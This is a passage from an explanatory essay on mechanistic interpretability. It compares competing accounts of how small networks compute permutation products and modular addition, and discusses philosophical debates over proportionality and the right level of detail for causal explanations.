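3. Score each candidate answer z by the trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹), where z⁻¹ is the inverse of z.

The trace is largest when z = xy, because the product is then the identity matrix. The hidden variables are the three matrices.

In their main S5 network, the traces for the standard and sign representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the output scores, and removing the rest did not change the loss. The two representations also accounted for almost all of the input weights. In the hidden units devoted to the standard representation, ρ(xy) explained only 11.3% of the variation, while ρ(x) and ρ(y) explained 39.6% and 37.1%. But removing the directions for ρ(xy) raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing, while removing the directions for ρ(x) and ρ(y) did not change the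 loss.

Chughtai and colleagues found similar patterns for seven groups, in both transformers and networks with a single MLP layer. The networks did not all learn the same representations, even when only their random starting weights differed. One puzzle was that networks trained on S5 learned the standard representation much more often than the *sign-standard* representation, which is also four-dimensional and equals the standard one multiplied by the sign.

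Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They found that L and R take only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. Except for the sign representation, they found no evidence that the network stores matrices or multiplies them.

One example is a hidden unit that detects whether xy moves the card in slot 5 to slot 1. Its value L(x) depends only on which slot's card x moves to slot 1, and R(y) depends only on where y sends the card in slot 5.

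| Slot | L(x), if x moves this slot's card to slot 1 | R(y), if y moves slot 5's card to this slot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

If y moves the card from slot 5 to slot 2 and x moves the card in slot 2 to slot 1, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0. The sum is 0 exactly when y moves the card from slot 5 into the slot that x moves to slot 1, so that xy moves the card from slot 5 to slot 1. Otherwise the sum is positive or negative. An active unit is therefore evidence that xy does not move the card from slot 5 to slot 1. ReLU also turns negative sums into 0, so the network needs other units with different values to cover those cases. There are 25 pairs of starting and ending slots, and knowing whether xy moves a card from the first slot to the second for every pair identifies the permutation.

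In this account, the hidden variables are which cosets contain x and y, and whether xy belongs to the coset that the unit detects. Across 228 networks, more than 99.2% of the units varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall, most of them by a factor of more than a million. When Stander and colleagues deleted the units that failed this test, 126 of the 128 S5 networks kept their full accuracy. The output weights of units that detected the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%, compared with about zero for units whose subgroups were related but whose cosets differed.

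### Why the same weights fit both accounts

The two accounts are closely related mathematically. Consider a list L whose value for x depends only on which card x moves to slot 1, and whose five possible values add up to zero, like those in the table. Any such list is a linear combination of entries of the standard representation's matrices. A researcher who breaks down weights of this form by representation will therefore find only the standard representation, while one who sorts them by coset will find five distinct values.

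The output scores also look alike under the two explanations. The trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹) in the standard representation is one less than the number of cards that xy and z send to the same slot. Each such card corresponds to one coset that contains both xy and z, so counting shared cosets ranks the answers in the same order as computing the trace. If z differs from xy by a single swap, for example, they agree on three cards, so they share three of these cosets and the trace is 2. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this link and argue that the scores follow the traces because the network counts cosets, not because it multiplies matrices.

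They also point out that the accounts cannot be equivalent. S5 has 156 subgroups but only seven irreducible representations, and the units for a given subgroup sometimes involved one representation in one network and a different one in another. Under the matrix account, these would be two different circuits, although they work in the same way.

### A third account

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, asked how the hidden units work together, a question neither earlier account had settled. Their explanation uses a *ρ-set*, a set of vectors that every matrix in a representation permutes. For the standard representation of S5, the smallest ρ-set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each slot. If a permutation moves the card in slot 5 to slot 1, its matrix sends the fifth vector to the first.

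The circuit computes the score of each answer z as

score(z) = −Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ · ReLU(bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′)

where the sum runs over every pair of vectors b and b′ in the ρ-set, and a is a fixed vector. The products of a with the five vectors give one number for each slot, such as the 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the table. Each hidden unit in the circuit subtracts one of these numbers from another and applies ReLU. The unit that detects a move from slot 5 to slot 1 is one of 25.

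This adds two facts to the coset account. All 25 units use the same five numbers, and all 25 pairs are present with equal weight. Together, these are enough to show why the right answer wins. We can write any answer z as "do y, make a stray move, then do x", and z is right when the stray move does nothing. Using the numbers in the table, the formula gives:

| Stray move | Score in the ρ-set circuit | Trace in the standard representation |
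|---|---|---|
| None (the right answer) | 8 | 4 |
| Swap slots 1 and 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Swap slots 1 and 5 | 0 | 2 |

The circuit starts from 8 and subtracts a penalty for each card that the stray move takes to a slot with a higher number in the table. Every stray move does this to at least one card, so only the right answer has no penalty. The matrix account gives all single swaps the same score, but the ρ-set circuit does not. This may be part of the reason that traces left about 15% of the variation in the scores unexplained.

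Wu and colleagues say that both earlier teams described the individual units correctly. They prove that a list of weights is both constant on cosets and built from a single irreducible representation exactly when it has the form bᵀρ(x)a, with b in a suitable ρ-set. Neither property alone guarantees this form. For example, a list that is constant on the cosets of a subgroup usually mixes several representations, so the coset account does not explain why each unit uses only one.

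The third account also explains the puzzle about the two four-dimensional representations. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has five vectors, so a full circuit needs 25 units. For the sign-standard representation it has ten, so the circuit needs 100. The fewer vectors a representation's smallest ρ-set has, the more often networks learn that representation.

### Proofs as a test of explanations

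Wu and colleagues did not rely on interventions to compare the accounts, because they had found that interventions can give the results the coset account predicts even in networks that cannot be using such cosets. Stander and colleagues had altered trained S5 networks in several ways and obtained the results that their coset account predicted. Wu and colleagues made the same changes to networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the only subgroups of the integers modulo 53 are the whole group and the one that contains only 0, so these networks cannot be sorting their inputs into exact cosets of the kind found in S5.

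| Change to the network | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of L only | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of L and R | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The interventions could have counted against the coset account, but passing them was only weak evidence in its favour.

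Their alternative is a *compact proof*. If someone understands how a network works, they should be able to guarantee its accuracy with less work than testing every input. For S5, that means fewer steps than running all 14,400 pairs. The checking program works as follows:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. Find the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer to the best wrong one. In the ρ-set circuit, the scores depend only on the stray move, so the margin is the same for every pair and a single run is enough.
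3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this difference. The real network must be right on all of them.

A false explanation can only produce a weak guarantee, not a false one, because the program checks the real weights in the third step.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5. The ρ-set program took 0.75 seconds on average, while testing every pair took 2.20 seconds. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. The researchers could not get a useful bound from the earlier explanations alone. The program they built from the coset account guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network, and the matrix account does not specify how the ReLU units multiply the matrices.

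The coset account doesn't specify which values the units should take on each coset, so the program had to assume the worst case, and Wu and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary. The 0% therefore shows that the account is incomplete, but not that it is wrong. The 0.75 seconds doesn't include the time needed to find the explanation, which involved making several attempts for each network and keeping the one with the best guarantee.

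Wu and colleagues' own account does not cover every network. In 45 of the 100, either the vector a differed between units or some of the pairs of vectors were missing. The guaranteed accuracy averaged 91.7% for the other 55 networks and 50.4% for all 100. Networks with an inconsistent a also had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a poorer solution. Where pairs were missing, Wu and colleagues suspect that the sum approximates an integral. The account failed for 48% of networks trained on S4, the permutations of four cards, and for 78% of those trained on A5, the even permutations of five. All the networks they examined had both of the properties that the earlier teams had found, so these properties are not enough to identify the algorithm.

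### The clock and the pizza

Addition modulo a number is also group multiplication, and researchers have proposed several algorithms for it too. The two best known describe different networks, unlike the accounts of S5. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Because 59 is prime, the only exact simplification from merging remainders is the trivial one, as with the counters described earlier. Both algorithms instead start by placing the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The number a sits at angle wa, where w is the angle between consecutive numbers.

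The *clock* algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found in earlier work, adds the angles wa and wb by multiplying coordinates, as in cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). It then scores each answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)). The clock is a special case of the matrix account of Chughtai and colleagues, with rotations as the matrices.

The *pizza* algorithm averages the two points instead. On a clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. Their midpoint is inside the circle, 0.26 of the way from the centre to the edge, at an angle of 15 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock, and 10 + 3 is 1 modulo 12. The method needs only absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute. But it fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre of the circle, although their sums are 8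 and 10.

The pizza algorithm's output scores have a factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, that the clock algorithm's scores lack. This factor is close to 0 when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, so the scores for those pairs are also close to 0. With a prime modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close, so networks use several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

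They found the clock in a transformer with ordinary attention and the pizza in one whose attention was fixed at a constant, which removes an easy way to multiply. They compared the two networks in two ways:

| Measure | Constant attention (pizza) | Ordinary attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the output's sensitivity to a and to b | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Variation in the right answer's score that remains when a − b is held fixed (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.85 |

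In the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention in different proportions and found a sharp change from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention increased. In wider networks, the change came at a higher share. Some networks may combine both algorithms, using the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. Many networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular arrangements of the numbers. The others included networks that arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves. Zhong and colleagues left those networks for future work.

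### Opening the MLP

In the pizza algorithm, the MLP block doubles the angle of the midpoint. Zhong and colleagues established this by running the block on every input. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked inside the block to find how it does this. They found that most hidden units respond to one circle and have a characteristic angle of φ on the input side and 2φ on the output side.

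This pattern allows the block to approximate an integral. If k is the angle between consecutive numbers on the circle, then

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c))

when φ runs over a full turn. The left side contains half the angle of a + b, which comes from the midpoint, and the right side contains the full angle. A computer can estimate the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, and each hidden unit supplies one rectangle. In the main network, which had 512 hidden units, the sum differed from the true integral by 3% to 5%.

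Studying the individual units gives a finer description of the doubling step and also explains why the pizza network's complete scores make it look like a clock. The clock formula fitted those scores better than the pizza formula did, with R² values (the share of variation explained) of 0.98 and 0.86, because each unit has a weak second signal at twice its main frequency. This signal helps the right answer most when a and b are nearly opposite, where the pizza method is weakest. For the part of the scores that comes from the absolute-value component of ReLU, the pizza formula fitted better, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.85. Zhong and colleagues had noticed extra circles with the same role but thought that they hardly mattered to the predictions.

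Yip and colleagues also used their account to bound the approximation's error without running every input. The bounds ranged from 48% to 70%, far above the true error but below the 100% that would mean no guarantee. The account does not fit every network. Of the 151 they trained, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every hidden unit. Among those 100, the output angle was close to twice the input angle in 78, and the angles were roughly evenly spaced in 54.

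### One description for both algorithms

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) instead looked for a description coarse enough to cover the clock, the pizza and networks without attention. They started from the Chinese remainder theorem, the general rule behind the earlier split of the modulo-12 counter into a modulo-3 and a modulo-4 counter. In group terms, each remainder places the answer in a coset, and only one number modulo 12 belongs to both cosets.

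A prime modulus has no such cosets, so they defined approximate ones. For example, a hidden unit might respond to a with cos(2π · 11a/n). If n is 66, the response repeats every six numbers, so 0, 6, 12 and so on all give 1, and the response depends only on the remainder modulo 6. If n is 67, the same numbers give 1, 0.996, 0.982 and so on, so neighbours in the sequence are nearly interchangeable. An *approximate coset* is a run of neighbours in such a sequence. In the *approximate Chinese remainder* algorithm, the network uses several frequencies. Each frequency narrows the answer to an approximate coset, and together they identify one number.

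To support their account, McCracken and colleagues fitted simple waves to the hidden units of networks with one to four layers. Replacing the units with these waves usually left accuracy at 100% across a wide range of training settings. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, and they prove that this many randomly chosen frequencies are likely to be enough. With a modulus of 66, all the architectures favoured frequencies that give exact cosets. This preference is the evidence most specific to their account, since neither the clock nor the pizza gives a reason to expect it.

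There are several exceptions. Yip and colleagues found that units in narrow networks often have a second frequency. A few units in very wide networks have half a frequency. In transformers with more than one layer, the later layers need an additional kind of wave that depends directly on a + b. One-layer networks that receive the numbers without a trainable embedding learn every possible frequency, and the number of these is roughly half the modulus. McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding an embedding or another layer changes this.

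They also suggest that networks learn exact or approximate cosets for every group. Their evidence comes from addition and from the permutation networks that Stander and colleagues studied, and they did not test any group in between. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that cosets are only part of the explanation for permutations.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes a different common description. Two positions on a circle together define a point on a torus, the surface of a ring, and the answer is a point on a circle. The hypothesis is that the clock, the pizza and two kinds of network without attention all compute the same map from the torus to the circle, but through different intermediate shapes. Any network that starts with circular positions and adds correctly computes this map almost by definition, so the intermediate shape is the informative part. For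 example, the midpoint of two nearly opposite numbers lies close to the centre of the circle, which is why the pizza needs additional circles and the clock does not.

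## When coarse and fine explanations compete

Two people can describe one network differently without disagreeing about it. To check whether they disagree, we can compare what their descriptions predict for the same change to the network.

If two algorithms are both exact abstractions of a network, use the same coordinates, and cover the same interventions on the network's units, their predictions can't contradict each other, whether the algorithms are nested or cross-cutting. After any one of these interventions, the network is in a single state. Each algorithm's prediction is that state translated into the algorithm's own variables, so both predictions are true of it.

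A conflict therefore requires something more, often an extra claim. The modulo-12 counter adds modulo 4 and also modulo 6, so these two descriptions conflict only if someone claims that the counter tracks nothing else. In the networks trained on permutations, the matrix team and the coset team both described the hidden units correctly but disagreed about which description was the algorithm. An extra claim can also concern untested inputs. "The network copies its first input" and "the network copies its second input" agree when the two inputs are equal, but they imply different outputs for (1, 0).

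Explanations can also conflict because they use different coordinates. In the two circuits that a relabelling makes equivalent, B1 and D1 always have the same value, but fixing B1 can change the output, while fixing D1 never does. The claim "the system uses whether the first pair matches" is therefore true in one set of coordinates and false in the other, and more swaps will not show which set to use.

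Descriptions that fit only approximately can contradict each other. If we align D with only q1 and q2 in the hand-built equality network, the algorithm whose output copies D and the repaired version with a longer rule give the same output on all sixteen inputs. But they make opposite predictions for the 32 swaps that the first algorithm gets wrong.

Total cholesterol is a well-known example from medicine of a coarse variable that causes this kind of trouble. It is the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from* explains that these have opposite effects on heart disease, so studies that use diet to change total cholesterol can reach opposite conclusions. A diet that adds 20 units of LDL raises the risk of disease, while one that adds 20 units of HDL lowers it, though both change the total by the same amount. *Well-defined interventions and causal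 variable choice* calls such a manipulation ambiguous. In the terms used here, the sum breaks the consistency condition, and anyone who reports a single effect of total cholesterol will contradict someone who measures LDL and HDL separately.

### The pigeon and the principle of proportionality

Even when two descriptions are both true, someone may claim that one is the better explanation. Philosophers have argued about such claims since long before anyone tried to interpret neural networks. Their standard example is a pigeon trained to peck at targets of any shade of red and at no others. When it pecks at a scarlet target, does it peck because the target is scarlet or because it is red?

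Most people prefer "red". Stephen Yablo, who introduced the example in 1992, explained the preference by a principle of *proportionality*, the idea that a cause should be specific enough to produce its effect and no more specific. James Woodward adapted the principle to his *interventionist* theory, in which X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. In this theory, a good explanation shows how the outcome would have differed under other conditions. In Woodward's 2010 version of the principle, a proportional explanation gives accurate information about when each value of the effect occurs and doesn't distinguish between causes that have the same effect.

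This rules out two ways of describing the scarlet target. A variable with the values "scarlet" and "not scarlet" wrongly implies that the pigeon would not have pecked at a crimson target. A variable with a separate value for every shade leads to no mistakes, but it distinguishes scarlet from crimson, which the pigeon treats alike.

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that the principle does not favor coarse explanations in the way its defenders want. Her argument applies to a variable with only two values, "scarlet" and "cyan". The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so each value of the cause goes with one value of the effect, just as with "red" and "not red". The principle therefore favors neither variable. For any event, we can pair the detailed state that actually occurred with any single detailed state that would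 have prevented the event, and the result is a fine-grained cause that satisfies the principle.

The obvious repair is to require a cause variable to cover the full range of circumstances that would or would not produce the effect, but when an event can come about in several ways, this favours explanations that combine them all. Franklin-Hall calls the requirement *exhaustivity*. "Red or not red" covers all colours, so it beats "scarlet or cyan". But if the pigeon also pecks when someone feeds it, tickles it or stimulates its brain electrically, the most exhaustive explanation is that it saw red or was fed, tickled or stimulated. Similarly, ecologists explain a fall in rabbit numbers by a rise in fox numbers, whereas exhaustivity would replace the foxes with a single cause that combines them with floods, hunters, influenza and earthquakes that collapse the burrows.

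| Values of the cause variable | Wrong about any colour? | Separates cases with the same effect? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet / not scarlet | Yes, other reds | Yes, scarlet from other reds | Food, tickling, stimulation |
| One value for each shade | No | Yes | Food, tickling, stimulation |
| Red / not red | No | No | Food, tickling, stimulation |
| Scarlet / cyan | No | No | All other colours, food, tickling, stimulation |
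| Red or fed or tickled or stimulated / none of these | No | No | Nothing |

Franklin-Hall also considers adding a preference for *stability*, which means that a causal relationship should depend on few background conditions. The long either-or cause needs more conditions than "red" does, because a red target works only if there is enough light, and food may work only if moving air carries its smell. Stability therefore seems to favor "red", but we can write the conditions into the variable: a red target in good light, or food in moving air, and so on. This variable satisfies all three requirements, yet we learn from it only that the pigeon was in one of the circumstances in which it pecks.

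On this view, the problem arises because interventionists accept anything with at least two values as a variable. Franklin-Hall sees two ways to limit the choice of variables. We could allow only those that match natural divisions in the world, though in practice this may mean copying whatever scientists already use. Or we could choose by human interests, as John Campbell does in preferring variables that people can manipulate.

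The same thing happens in the hand-built equality network. If we sort the patterns of the whole first layer as coarsely as possible while still predicting the answer, we get two classes, the patterns that lead to "yes" and those that lead to "no". Patterns with both pairs equal are in the same class as patterns with both pairs unequal, so we can't recover B1 or B2 from the classes. If we instead look only at p1 and p2, and merge two patterns when they have the same effect whatever the other units hold, we merge (1, 0) with (0, 1), keep (0, 0) separate, and get B1. Proportionality thus gives the right values once someone has chosen a group of units, but it does not determine which group to choose.

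### Replies to the objection

*Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem* (Blanchard, 2020) defends interventionism by comparing the information in each explanation. From "red rather than not red" we can work out that a cyan target would have prevented the pecking, so this explanation contains everything in "scarlet rather than cyan" and more. The either-or explanation, that the pigeon saw red or was fed or was tickled, lacks some of the information in "red rather than not red". From it we can't tell whether changing the colour alone would have made a difference, since the pigeon might have been responding to a tickle.

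Blanchard therefore restricts exhaustivity to alternatives that exclude one another. Covering more shades counts in an explanation's favour because a target can't be both scarlet and crimson, but covering tickling doesn't, because a pigeon can see a red target while someone tickles it. Proportionality then ranks "red" above "scarlet" but level with the either-or cause. A separate rule, *specificity*, favours "red", because citing the either-or cause suggests that stopping the tickling or the feeding might have prevented the pecking, when neither was going on.

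This explains our preferences well as long as colour, tickling and feeding are separate variables. But suppose a variable has the values "red target, no tickling, no food" and "non-red target, no tickling, no food". A non-red target with tickling excludes both values, so Blanchard's rule now counts it as an alternative, and exhaustivity favours the either-or cause again. Specificity still favours the colour explanation. Both rules apply only when other things are equal, so they don't settle which explanation is better. Franklin-Hall's question about where the variables come from remains open. *The Problem of Logically Complex Causes* describes a problem that either-or variables also create for Woodward's definition of an intervention.

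Woodward accepts that variables need their own criteria, and defends several for causal analysis in a paper on variable choice. *Explanatory Autonomy* (Woodward 2018) also revises proportionality in response to Franklin-Hall. On this revised account, a causal claim can go wrong by asserting a dependence that does not exist or by omitting one that does, and it is more proportional when it represents more of the real dependences. "Scarlet rather than cyan" is inferior because it omits what happens with every other colour.

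The revised principle drops the requirement that each value of the cause have its own effect. Shapiro and Sober pointed out an odd consequence of that requirement. If Y is 6 whenever X is 3 or 22, "Y is 6 because X is 3 or 22" would be a better explanation than "Y is 6 because X is 3". But without the requirement, the coarse variable loses its advantage over a complete fine one. In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, Kinney and Lombrozo give the example of a light bulb controlled by an on–off switch or by a dial with ten positions, five of which turn the bulb on. Under the revised principle, both variables are equally proportional. Woodward's principle therefore permits a coarse explanation that loses nothing, but does not show that it is better.

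*Conditional irrelevance* justifies the coarse explanation. Once we know that the target is red, its exact shade makes no further difference to the pecking. In the equality network, once we know that B1 is 0, it makes no further difference whether p1 or p2 is the active unit. *Autonomy generalised* extends this idea to partial irrelevance, where some finer details matter and others do not.

Woodward also denies that a more detailed theory explains more just because the answer follows from it in principle. Superconductivity should follow from the theory of electrons that Richard Feynman helped to create, but he said in the 1950s that he did not understand why it occurs. For Woodward, an explanation must show how the outcome depends on particular factors. By this standard, a file of weights does not yet explain a network's answer, although the answer follows from the weights.

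Fang and Zhang (2024), in *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation*, offer the most systematic reply. They draw on causal feature learning, a machine learning method that builds variables by grouping all the fine states with the same effect. A cause variable has *determinate* effects if setting it to a given value has the same result however this is done. This is the consistency condition applied to one chosen effect. The proportional cause is the coarsest variable with determinate effects. "Scarlet or cyan" is not proportional, because "red or not red" is coarser and also has determinate effects.

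Fang and Zhang then prove that coarse claims of this kind are more informative than finer ones. If a variable is a determinate cause, so is every finer version of it. "Red or not red makes a determinate difference to pecking" therefore implies the same about scarlet or cyan, and about every other pair of a red shade and a non-red shade, but a claim about one pair does not imply the claim about red. The coarse state is still less informative than the finer one, since "the target was red" leaves the shade unknown.

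This answers the half of Franklin-Hall's objection about scarlet and cyan. The half about nearly empty explanations depends on which states we include before grouping them. If the states are colours, the coarsest determinate variable is "red or not red". If each state also includes whether the pigeon is fed or tickled, "not red" no longer has a determinate effect, and the coarsest determinate variable is the long either-or cause.

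The result also depends on which effect is being explained. Suppose the modulo-12 counter lights its lamp at multiples of 4. The coarsest determinate cause of the lamp's present state is whether the total is a multiple of 4, but knowing this isn't enough to predict the lamp's next state. The lamp is off at totals of 1 and 3, for example, and adding 1 turns it on only from 3. To predict the lamp after any further inputs, we need the full remainder modulo 4. The same principle can therefore lead to different levels of detail when we explain one output and when we explain the counting process.

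Kinney and Lombrozo raise another difficulty with explanations that do lose information. Suppose one brand of cigarette is slightly more dangerous than the others. A variable that includes the brand predicts cancer better than "smokes or does not smoke", so proportionality favours it. But someone who only wants to avoid cancer may reasonably ignore the brand, because the advice is not to smoke any of them. Kinney and Lombrozo conclude that an acceptable level of detail can depend on what a person wants to do.

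Woodward replies by distinguishing such cases from those in which a coarse description loses almost nothing. The temperature and pressure of a dilute gas predict its other large-scale properties nearly as well as the positions and velocities of all its molecules do, and physics explains why, regardless of anyone's interests. Where a real loss has to be traded against simplicity or saved effort, Woodward doubts that there is one correct trade-off. Explanations of trained networks that score 90% or 70% on interchange interventions usually involve a real loss, so the philosophical defence of coarse descriptions that lose almost nothing does not cover them.

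### Can a coarse description carry more causal information?

In 2013, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, argued that a coarse description can carry more causal information than the fine description it summarises, and called this *causal emergence*. They measured causal information with *effective information*, for which we set a system to each of its states equally often, let it run for one step, and calculate how many bits the next state reveals about the state we set.

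Here is a small example with four states. Each row gives the probabilities of the next state.

| Set to | Next is 1 | Next is 2 | Next is 3 | Next is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If we set all four states equally often, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four, so its uncertainty is 2 bits. Knowing which state we set reduces the uncertainty to log₂3, or 1.585 bits, for states 1 to 3, and to zero for state 4. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.585 = 1.189 bits. The effective information is the difference, 2 − 1.189 = 0.811 bits.

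We can now group states 1, 2 and 3 as A and call state 4 B. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. If we set A and B equally often, the uncertainty about the next state is 1 bit, and knowing which one we set removes all of it. The effective information is therefore 1 bit, which is higher than for the fine description. The fine description scores lower because it distinguishes among states 1, 2 and 3, whose differences have no effect on what happens next.

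The main objection is that the two scores come from different experiments. Setting A and B equally often puts the system in state 4 half the time, whereas the fine calculation puts it there a quarter of the time. If we repeat the fine calculation with state 4 set half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time, the uncertainty about the next state is 1.792 bits and the average remaining uncertainty is 0.792 bits. The score is the difference, 1 bit, so the coarse description loses its advantage. In general, the best score of a coarse description is never higher than the best score of the fine one, because we can reproduce any intervention on coarse states by choosing among the fine states within them, and sorting the results into groups cannot add information.

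Hoel later compared a coarse description to a code that brings a noisy communication channel close to its full capacity. On this interpretation, the fine system sets the limit, and the coarse description helps approach that limit without adding causal information.

Effective information is also a doubtful guide to explaining networks. If we set the two inputs of an exact logical AND to each of their four combinations equally often, the answer is true a quarter of the time, and the effective information is again 0.811 bits. If we replace the inputs with one variable for whether both are true, and set its two values equally often, we get 1 bit. The variable that already contains the answer, which Pîslar and colleagues call the trivial algorithm, therefore scores higher. For the modulo-12 counter, the finer description scores higher instead. If the counter receives the same number at every step,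 the full state scores log₂12, or 3.58 bits, while the remainder modulo 6 scores 2.58 and modulo 4 scores 2.

### Purposes and levels in interpretability research

Some interpretability researchers think it is a mistake to look for a single best level. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) object in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* to the common aim of finding a network's natural divisions. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without treating one of these as the true level. A neuroscientist can treat the firing of a neuron as a basic step in one mechanism and then explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels in another. On this view, which philosophers call *explanatory pluralism*, we should judge a way of dividing a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, so the best division for controlling outputs may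 not be the best for detecting deception.

Pluralism works well for exact abstractions because they can't contradict one another. It is less helpful when explanations are approximate. Two researchers with the same purpose may have algorithms that predict different results for the same swap, and then at least one prediction is false, however useful both algorithms are. A purpose can justify ignoring the swap, but the researcher should then say that the explanation does not cover it.

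He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* that researchers need to combine several levels of analysis. They use the three levels that David Marr proposed for studying the brain: what a system computes, which representations and steps it uses, and which physical parts carry them out. A cash register, for example, computes sums, but it may work in decimal or binary and be built from gears or silicon. To add 89 and 12 in decimal, it adds 9 and 2, writes 1 and carries 1, and ends up with 101. In binary, it adds 1011001 and 0001100 to get 1100101, which is the same number reached through different digits and carries.

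Marr's levels are different from degrees of granularity, since a description of the steps can itself be coarse or fine. But He and colleagues' point that levels must be consistent applies to both, so findings at one level limit what can be true at another. If we open the register and find components that can only be on or off, its basic units are less likely to be decimal digits. He and colleagues also recommend that each study state the level of its claim. "This model completes sentences grammatically", "it finds the subject and then determines whether it is singular", and "these neurons encode whether the subject is singular" need different evidence, and the first can be true when the other two are false.

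If several descriptions are legitimate, we also need to know when two of them are the same explanation in different words. Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other, a rule they call *interpretive equivalence*.

We can apply the rule to the two people who explained the equality network, one with B1 alone and the other with B2 alone. Another network could compute B1, then check whether B1 equals A3, and then whether that result equals A4. It would give the right answer on every input. The algorithm with B1 would describe this network, but the algorithm with B2 would not, because no unit records whether A3 equals A4. The two explanations are therefore different interpretations, although both are true of the hand-built network.

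The rule works only if we fix the level of detail and the allowed alignments first. Sun and Toneva prove that otherwise any two networks with the same outputs would count as equivalent, because a model with only an input and an output is an abstraction of both. We can also build a third network that runs the two side by side and averages their answers, so that each is an abstraction of the combination. The equality circuit and the program that counts ones would then have the same interpretation, and we would learn nothing from comparing interpretations that we couldn't learn from comparing outputs.

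Nobody can list every network that implements an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with a score called *congruity*:

1. Take two networks and make variants of each by changing components that do not matter for the task.
2. Measure how well a linear map can turn the activations of one network into those of another.
3. Check whether each network is more similar to its own variant than to the other network, and repeat this many times.
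4. Give a score near 1 if the answer is yes about half the time, since the similarities then do not distinguish the networks, and near 0 if it is always yes.

They tested the score on transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Of the six known algorithms they used for this task, four sort the list first and two look for duplicates. They made 100 transformers of different sizes and weights for each algorithm. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting network and one duplicate-finding network averaged 0.01. The score therefore seems to reflect partial similarity as well as exact equivalence.

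Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters on the indirect object task. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If these scores are right, a researcher could study a small Pythia model on this task and apply the result to a much larger one. The evidence is weaker than for the sorting task because nobody knows these models' algorithms. Sun and Toneva instead checked their scores against earlier studies of attention-head circuits, but Li and Subramani's component-level results suggest that such circuits can look alike even for unrelated tasks.

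Intermediate scores are also hard to interpret. When researchers compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it identifies parts of speech, the score was 0.48 for tokens in general. It was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, as they had expected for tokens that depend mostly on grammar. But the 0.48 for two such different tasks is slightly above the 0.43 for two algorithms that both begin by sorting a list, so the same score can't mean the same degree of similarity in both experiments.

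Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the level at which congruity compares two networks depends entirely on the changes used to make the variants. If we vary only whole attention heads, we treat everything inside the remaining heads as part of the interpretation. If we also vary neurons within those heads' layers, we treat networks as equivalent even though the coarser procedure might tell them apart. Congruity lets us compare two networks without describing their algorithms, but we still have to decide which differences between networks do not matter.

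## How researchers choose and justify a level of detail

Researchers choose whether to start with attention heads, neurons or features based on their purpose and computing budget, how well a level predicts behaviour on new inputs, how short it makes the description, or simply what earlier work used. Proportionality does not determine this starting point.

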